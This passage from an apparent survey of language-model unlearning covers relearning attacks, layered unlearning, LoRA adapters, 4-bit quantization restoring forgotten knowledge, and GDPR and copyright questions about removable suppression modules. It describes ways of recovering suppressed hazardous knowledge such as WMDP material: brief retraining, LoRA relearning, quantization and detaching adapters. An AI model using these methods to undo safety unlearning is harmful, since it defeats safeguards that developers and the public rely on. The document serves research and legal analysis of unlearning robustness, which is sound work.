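Deeb and Roger also tested a setup that resembles an adapter on a frozen model. They froze the second half of a model's layers and trained the first half on the birthdays until the model answered 98% correctly. They then froze the first half, which now held the knowledge, and trained only the second half to forget some of the birthdays and remember the others. Accuracy was 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Training on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. This experiment didn't use an adapter,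 but EUL and UUE also leave the knowledge in frozen weights and train another part to suppress it, so there is good reason to expect that further training could expose it in those systems too.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the information is gone. If the model hides each fact by a separate mechanism, training on T may leave the mechanisms that hide V untouched. The test also works only for independent facts. It can't easily show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, where training on some problems helps with others.

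### Layered Unlearning

Standard unlearning may be easy to reverse because one shared mechanism suppresses everything in the forget set, so that training on any part of the set removes the suppression from all of it. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, try to build several mechanisms instead. They split the forget set into parts A, B and C and unlearn in three stages:

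1. Forget A while retaining B and C.
2. Forget A and B while retaining C.
3. Forget all three.

Because the model must still retain B and C at the end of the first stage, it has to suppress A without affecting them. Later retraining the model on C removes the suppression added in the last stage, but the suppression of A from the earlier stages should remain.

Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP questions, using RMU and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. They retrained each unlearned model on one part of the forget set and tested it on another. After retraining on C, accuracy on A was 43% with ordinary RMU and 26% with the layered version, which is almost the level of guessing. Layering didn't help in the opposite direction. After retraining on A, accuracy on C was 45% with ordinary RMU and 50% with the layered version.

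Training on raw text about the subject instead of multiple-choice questions weakened RMU's protection. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over all six combinations of a retrained part and a tested part. Lower accuracy means better resistance.

| Method | Retrained on questions: standard | Layered | Retrained on raw text: standard | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 42.5 | 38.5 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
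| SimNPO | 50.8 | 41.8 | 50.5 | 41.7 |

Layering therefore improves resistance, though most scores remain far above 25%. Qian and colleagues describe the improvement as weaker for SimNPO. RMU has the largest single gain, but SimNPO gains more on these averages and keeps its advantage when the attacker uses raw text, where RMU's average gain is less than one point.

The earliest part is the best protected, so a developer could put the most sensitive material there. But if the attacker already has some of that material, the order offers little protection for the rest with RMU. More parts also make the method harder to use, because each stage needs its own settings and the model has to distinguish every part from every other.

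Greater resistance to recovery doesn't mean that the model has lost more information. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss knowledge hidden by separate mechanisms, and layering is designed to create such mechanisms. The original facts may still be in the weights, and a different kind of training could recover them.

Another approach is to train the model so that its forgetting survives small changes to the weights. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) does this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose training loss stays low when they change slightly. This made NPO, RMU and gradient difference more resistant to relearning on WMDP, but the resistance fell quickly as the relearning data included more forgotten examples.

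### Do adapters resist relearning better?

A merged adapter of rank 8 changes each weight matrix in at most eight directions, and the correction that would undo it, −BA, also has rank 8. This could make relearning easier, because it only needs to find a low-rank change. But an adapter can change the weights a lot in those directions, whereas training all the weights often changes them very little, so the adapter's change could also be harder to undo.

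In a fair test, researchers would make two copies of a model unlearn the same data with the same loss, one through an adapter and the other through changes to all its weights. They would then merge the adapter, check that both models had forgotten equally and were equally useful, and give both the same further training.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) comes closest to testing recovery after a merge. It applied four unlearning losses with full training and with LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64, then measured which parts of the hidden representations changed during unlearning and which recovered during relearning. In every case, most of the change was in the directions along which the representations vary most, and these directions also recovered most. Adapters therefore share a weakness of full-weight unlearning, but we can't infer from the similar pattern of recovery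 which of the two would resist relearning longer.

Other evidence is indirect and mixed. One epoch of relearning reduced BLADE's overall score more than that of PDU, which changes all the weights. O3's adapter resisted relearning much better than SOPO, another full-weight method. Neither comparison isolates the effect of using an adapter, because the methods also had different losses and O3 has a detector that adjusts its adapter. Liu and colleagues report that LUNE had better adversarial robustness with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but we can't tell from that score how the model would respond to further training.

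An attacker can also use adapters to recover forgotten knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) unlearned by changing all the weights, then retrained the models either fully or with LoRA. LoRA brought the knowledge back faster and more effectively, even though it trained far fewer parameters. Recovery depended more on how closely the retraining text matched the forgotten text in sentence structure than on whether they shared a topic, so a developer can't rule out recovery by keeping the forgotten subject out of later training data.

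### Compression to 4 bits

Developers often store a finished model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, a process called *quantization*. The simplest version rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size s. With N bits, the step for a group of weights is

s = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1).

If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.8/8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8/128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits.

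Suppose one of the original weights is 0.32, which rounds to 0.3 at 4 bits. If unlearning lowers it to 0.30, it still rounds to 0.3, so the change of 0.02 is lost. If unlearning lowers it to 0.24, it rounds to 0.2, so the change survives and grows from 0.08 to 0.1. At 8 bits the smaller change survives too, because 0.32 rounds to about 0.319 and 0.30 stays at 0.30.

The result also depends on where a weight starts. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, lowering one from 0.26 to 0.24 changes its stored value from 0.3 to 0.2. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, a change of 0.02 alters the stored value of about a fifth of them, and a change of 0.0002 alters about one in 500. Unlearning that makes tiny changes to every weight can therefore leave the compressed model nearly identical to a compressed copy of the original.

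*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) drew attention to this problem. In its opening example, compression raised the model's retention of the supposedly forgotten knowledge to about 89%. TULIP's results at 4 bits suggest that later methods can have the same weakness. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (September 2026) still examines why forgetting fails under compression.

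Compression doesn't always restore knowledge. It had no effect on the collapsed model that Xu and colleagues tested, probably because a hundred rounds of gradient ascent had moved its weights much further.

### LoRA before compression

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, propose LoRA as a way to keep quantization from undoing unlearning. They trained adapters on Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books or news articles from MUSE, then merged them into the weights before rounding. This order tests whether the unlearning survives rounding, which would not have been at risk if they had rounded only the frozen model and left the adapter in full precision.

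The abstract reports these results at 4 bits:

| Forget set and method | Measure | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, NPO with retained data | Utility | 50.17 | 58.10 |
| News, gradient difference | Utility | 40.06 | 44.82 |
| Books, gradient ascent with a KL penalty | PrivLeak | −25.68 | −5.86 |

The PrivLeak result is the most relevant to recovery, because the move towards the ideal score of zero suggests that more of the unlearning survived compression. Memorisation of the books was also near zero in this case. The other two rows show that the compressed model was more useful, but not that it forgot more. The abstract presents the utility gain on the books as the largest, so the typical gain is smaller.

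Abitante and colleagues argue that low rank concentrates the unlearning and so makes the changes large enough to survive. But a change concentrated in a few directions can still be spread over many weights. A rank-one adapter with B = (1, 1) and A = (0.02, 0.02) changes all four weights of a 2 × 2 matrix by 0.02, and in the example above a change of that size could vanish. For a given total squared change, the average squared change per weight is the same at any rank.

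Larger training steps are a better explanation. The adapters were trained with learning rates of at least 10⁻⁴, whereas full training for unlearning typically uses between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. LoRA also multiplies BA by a constant, which the researchers varied between 0.5 and 2. Low rank may help indirectly if it lets a developer take these larger steps without ruining the model. Abitante and colleagues also credit LoRA's ability to target selected layers, but their search chose adapters in every linear layer, so layer selection can't explain these results.

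Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, concentrate the change in selected layers without using adapters. They divide the size of each layer's gradient on the forget set by its size on the retain set, then train the layers with the highest ratios. A layer with gradient sizes of 6 and 2 (ratio 3) ranks above one with 8 and 8 (ratio 1). They report less remaining memorisation at 4 bits than competing methods, but say that this doesn't guarantee erasure. Large changes can therefore survive compression even when they are made without LoRA.

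Even if the unlearning survives compression, someone who has the adapter can still subtract it from the merged model. In the example, unlearning lowered a weight from 0.32 to 0.24, and rounding stored it as 0.2. Someone with the adapter can add back the 0.08 it subtracted to get 0.28. The error is 0.04, and it can never exceed half a rounding step, the same limit as for an ordinary 4-bit copy of the original model.

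## Whether a removable module satisfies an erasure request

A company that receives an erasure request could attach a module that stops its chatbot from mentioning the person, and keep the weights that learned about her. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues think this breaks the law. Their objection to EUL is that the old behaviour returns when someone removes the added layers, "thus contradicting privacy laws". They don't set out the legal steps, but the argument needs four premises:

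1. The frozen weights contain personal data about her.
2. The operator still holds those weights.
3. The duty to erase covers data in this form.
4. Blocking access to data doesn't count as erasing them.

The main law is Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It entitles a person to "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies, such as that the person has withdrawn consent or that the company processed the data unlawfully. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

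The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national regulators, applied the GDPR to trained models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. Regulators must take the opinion into account, but it doesn't bind the courts. It also doesn't discuss detachable modules, so what follows about them is inference unless a law or ruling is named.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

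A trained model usually has no separate record about a person that the operator could find and delete. The EDPB nevertheless considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a mathematical form from which someone could extract the original information. Regulators should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. To qualify, the likelihood of each of the following must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

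- someone extracts her data directly from the model
- someone obtains her data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

The assessment covers all means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. Some models can't qualify, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

A module that blocks output can help stop queries from revealing personal data, but it doesn't protect the frozen weights from someone who has the files. The EDPB asks regulators to consider direct access to the model, and notes that measures aimed at outputs may not reduce the risk of direct extraction. Detaching a module is quick and needs no special equipment, so an operator would struggle to show that nobody is reasonably likely to do it. Strict access controls might help the operator's case, because the EDPB accepts that regulators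 may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use.

The operator should therefore test the model with the module off. If thorough attacks extract nothing about the person, the weights may not contain her data in the legal sense. In that case, the first premise is false and the module was unnecessary.

The EDPB's test concerns everyone in the training data, whereas an erasure request concerns one person. A model that reveals a stranger's phone number isn't anonymous, but this doesn't prove that it contains the requester's medical history. An operator could also erase her data without making the model anonymous for everyone else.

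An operator that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with documents. If the regulator can't confirm from these documents that the safeguards are effective, it can find that the operator has failed to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB suggests tests for membership inference, repetition of training text and reconstruction of training data, among other attacks, but says that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks in that test. A good score on TOFU or WMDP with the module attached would therefore be weak evidence about the frozen weights.

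### Whether the operator still holds the data

The second premise is usually easy to check, since the original weights remain intact under the module. The GDPR counts storage as processing, so an operator that never runs the model without its module is still processing any personal data in the frozen weights.

A business that only queries another company's model doesn't hold the weights, so a request to erase data from the weights would have to go to the provider. Some unlearning methods also create material that the operator may have to erase, such as the matrix that EUL computes from the forgotten text or the vectors that O3 keeps for its detector.

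### Whether the duty covers weights

Article 17 applies to personal data in general and makes no exception for data in model parameters. Its wording therefore covers weights that contain a person's data, provided that a ground for erasure applies and no exception does.

The EDPB's discussion of unlawful training supports this reading. A regulator may order an operator to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, the regulator may order the operator to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. The regulator can act even if nobody has requested erasure. But the EDPB doesn't say that every valid request from an individual requires a change to the weights.

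Blanco-Justicia and colleagues cite the second paragraph of Article 17 for the idea that erasure should take account of "available technology and the cost of implementation". But that paragraph requires an operator that has made the data public to take reasonable steps to tell other organisations that the person has asked for erasure. The cost affects which of those steps are reasonable, but the paragraph doesn't limit the operator's duty to erase its own copy.

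The EDPB lists technical and financial feasibility as a factor in a regulator's choice of remedy for unlawful processing, along with the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the violation and the amount of data. Retraining is one of the remedies a regulator may consider.

Whether retraining is disproportionate depends largely on when the model learned the data. If it learned them in a short fine-tuning run, as in the EUL experiments, the company could repeat that run and would have little reason to use a module instead. If a large model learned a fact about one person in pretraining, repeating all of pretraining to remove it would be much harder to justify. A regulator might then accept a safeguard, although Article 17 itself doesn't offer one as a substitute for erasure.

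### Whether suppression can count as erasure

The GDPR doesn't define erasure, which leaves room to argue that reliable suppression is enough. Search engines provide the best precedent. A person can ask Google to apply the right to be forgotten by listing web pages and the searches that lead to them. If Google agrees, it removes the pages from the search results, but they stay on the web. A chatbot that no longer answers questions about a person gives her similar protection.

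Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe this practice and leave open how it would apply to language models. The comparison is imperfect because the page belongs to a publisher that may have its own right to keep it, whereas a chatbot's operator is responsible for the weights it keeps.

The EDPB also mentions output filters, unlearning and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", but it does so when discussing whether a company may process personal data without consent, which is a separate question from whether suppression satisfies an erasure request. A company may do this if it has a legitimate interest that people's own interests and rights don't override. Filters and unlearning are among the extra safeguards that can help a company meet this test, and the EDPB warns against confusing such safeguards with what the law already requires.

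A module could still help the operator indirectly. If it reduces the risk enough to make the processing lawful, the person can't demand erasure on the ground that the processing was unlawful. She can also object to processing based on a legitimate interest, and the operator must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. A module that reliably keeps her illness out of the chatbot's answers would strengthen the operator's case. If the operator won on this basis, it would have no duty to erase the data, whether or not the module counts as erasure.

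The claim by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues is therefore too broad. A removable layer doesn't violate privacy law merely because the old behaviour returns without it. But if the frozen model can reveal the data of a person with a valid right to erasure, an operator that keeps the model has probably not met its duty by adding a layer. The operator can still use the layer to stop the model from disclosing that data while it prepares a retrained version.

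### Copyright and memorised works

Copyright law raises the similar question of whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work. Courts in Germany and England gave different answers in November 2025.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich I Regional Court, LG München I (2025), considered the lyrics of nine German songs. With web search off, GEMA, which manages music rights, had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. The court compared the answers with the originals and found that the models had memorised the lyrics. According to PwC's summary of the ruling, *LG München*, the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

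The court treated memorisation as a reproduction under German copyright law. According to the editors' summary at the head of the judgment, this is because the work has a physical form in the model and someone can make it perceptible indirectly. It doesn't matter that the work is broken up into parameters, or that nobody can identify a distinct record of it.

The court issued one order against reproducing the lyrics in the models and another against reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. A module that reliably blocked the lyrics would address the second order. It probably wouldn't satisfy the first, because the frozen weights would still contain what the court regards as a copy. OpenAI could argue that the lyrics were no longer perceptible, but it could make them perceptible again by switching the module off. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an appeal was still pending in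 September 2026.

The same court made a similar pair of orders in July 2026 against the company behind Suno, a music generator. LG München I (2026) prohibited it from storing several songs in Germany "in the form of parameters or other data structures" in its models. The collecting society that brought the case had entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and said it had chosen the output that showed the infringement most clearly. The society also argued that Suno's safeguards prevented the model from repeating songs but didn't affect what the model had memorised. The orders alone don't show whether the court accepted this argument.

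England's High Court decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) a week before the first Munich ruling. Getty, a photo agency, had accepted that there was no evidence Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that the company had brought into the country. The judge agreed that an intangible object could be an infringing copy, but rejected the claim because "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

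The rulings conflict less than they seem to. In Munich, GEMA showed that the models could reproduce particular lyrics. As William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains, Getty didn't claim that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because creating its weights in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. The English ruling therefore doesn't establish what would happen if a claimant proved that a model had memorised a work.

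If the weights contain no copy, the operator has no reason under copyright law to erase them, and blocking infringing outputs may be enough. Getty dropped its separate claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts behind it, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge allowed Getty to appeal against the finding on infringing copies. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* still listed the appeal as pending in May 2026.

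Neither ruling settles what the GDPR requires. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out that copyright protects the wording of a text, whereas a model can violate someone's privacy in any words. A model that must not reveal that a man was born in Paris must not say he was born in the City of Light either. Weights could therefore contain personal data without containing a copy of any document. For the same reason, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues accept output filters as a remedy for copyright problems but want the weights changed in response to erasure requests. The Munich ruling suggests that filters may not always be enough for copyright.

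### One request in three settings

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a public language model on letters from customers who have consented. One of them mentions that she has multiple sclerosis. She later withdraws her consent and asks the insurer to erase her data, and no exception to her right to erasure applies. The insurer deletes the letter and trains an adapter to make the model forget it, but the model still reveals her illness when the adapter is off.

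If the insurer keeps the fine-tuned weights and runs the model as an online service, customers can only send questions, and a good adapter may make them very unlikely to learn about her illness. But the insurer still holds weights that can reveal it, and its staff can switch the adapter off, so the adapter alone is unlikely to satisfy her request. The insurer could instead fine-tune the public model, which was not trained on the letter, on the remaining letters. It would then have to delete the old weights and their backups. The insurer could hardly call this disproportionate, since it requires only another round of fine-tuning.

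In the second setting, the insurer merges the adapter into the weights and publishes the result. The EDPB expects regulators to consider a wider range of attacks on a public model, because an unknown number of people can try unknown methods on it. If further training on other customers' letters would make the model reveal her illness again, a regulator would have to ask whether an attacker is reasonably likely to have such letters. The insurer's case is strongest if it has destroyed the adapter and the earlier weights, and many different recovery attacks fail. If it keeps the earlier weights, it still holds her data, even if the published model resists attack well.

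The insurer also can't delete copies that other people have downloaded. If it later finds that the merged model reveals her illness, it may have to notify the organisations that use the model. The EDPB mentions this duty, under Article 19 of the GDPR, for a developer whose model another company has deployed.

Releasing the fine-tuned model and the adapter as separate files is the hardest option to defend. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the adapter and ask about her illness, so the insurer has in effect published that information. The EDPB gives weight to filters that a company deploying another developer's model "cannot circumvent or influence", but such a company could leave this adapter out. The result would be different if the insurer had left the public model unchanged and trained only an adapter on the letters. It could then delete that adapter and train a new one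 without her letter, although this would not affect copies that others had already downloaded.
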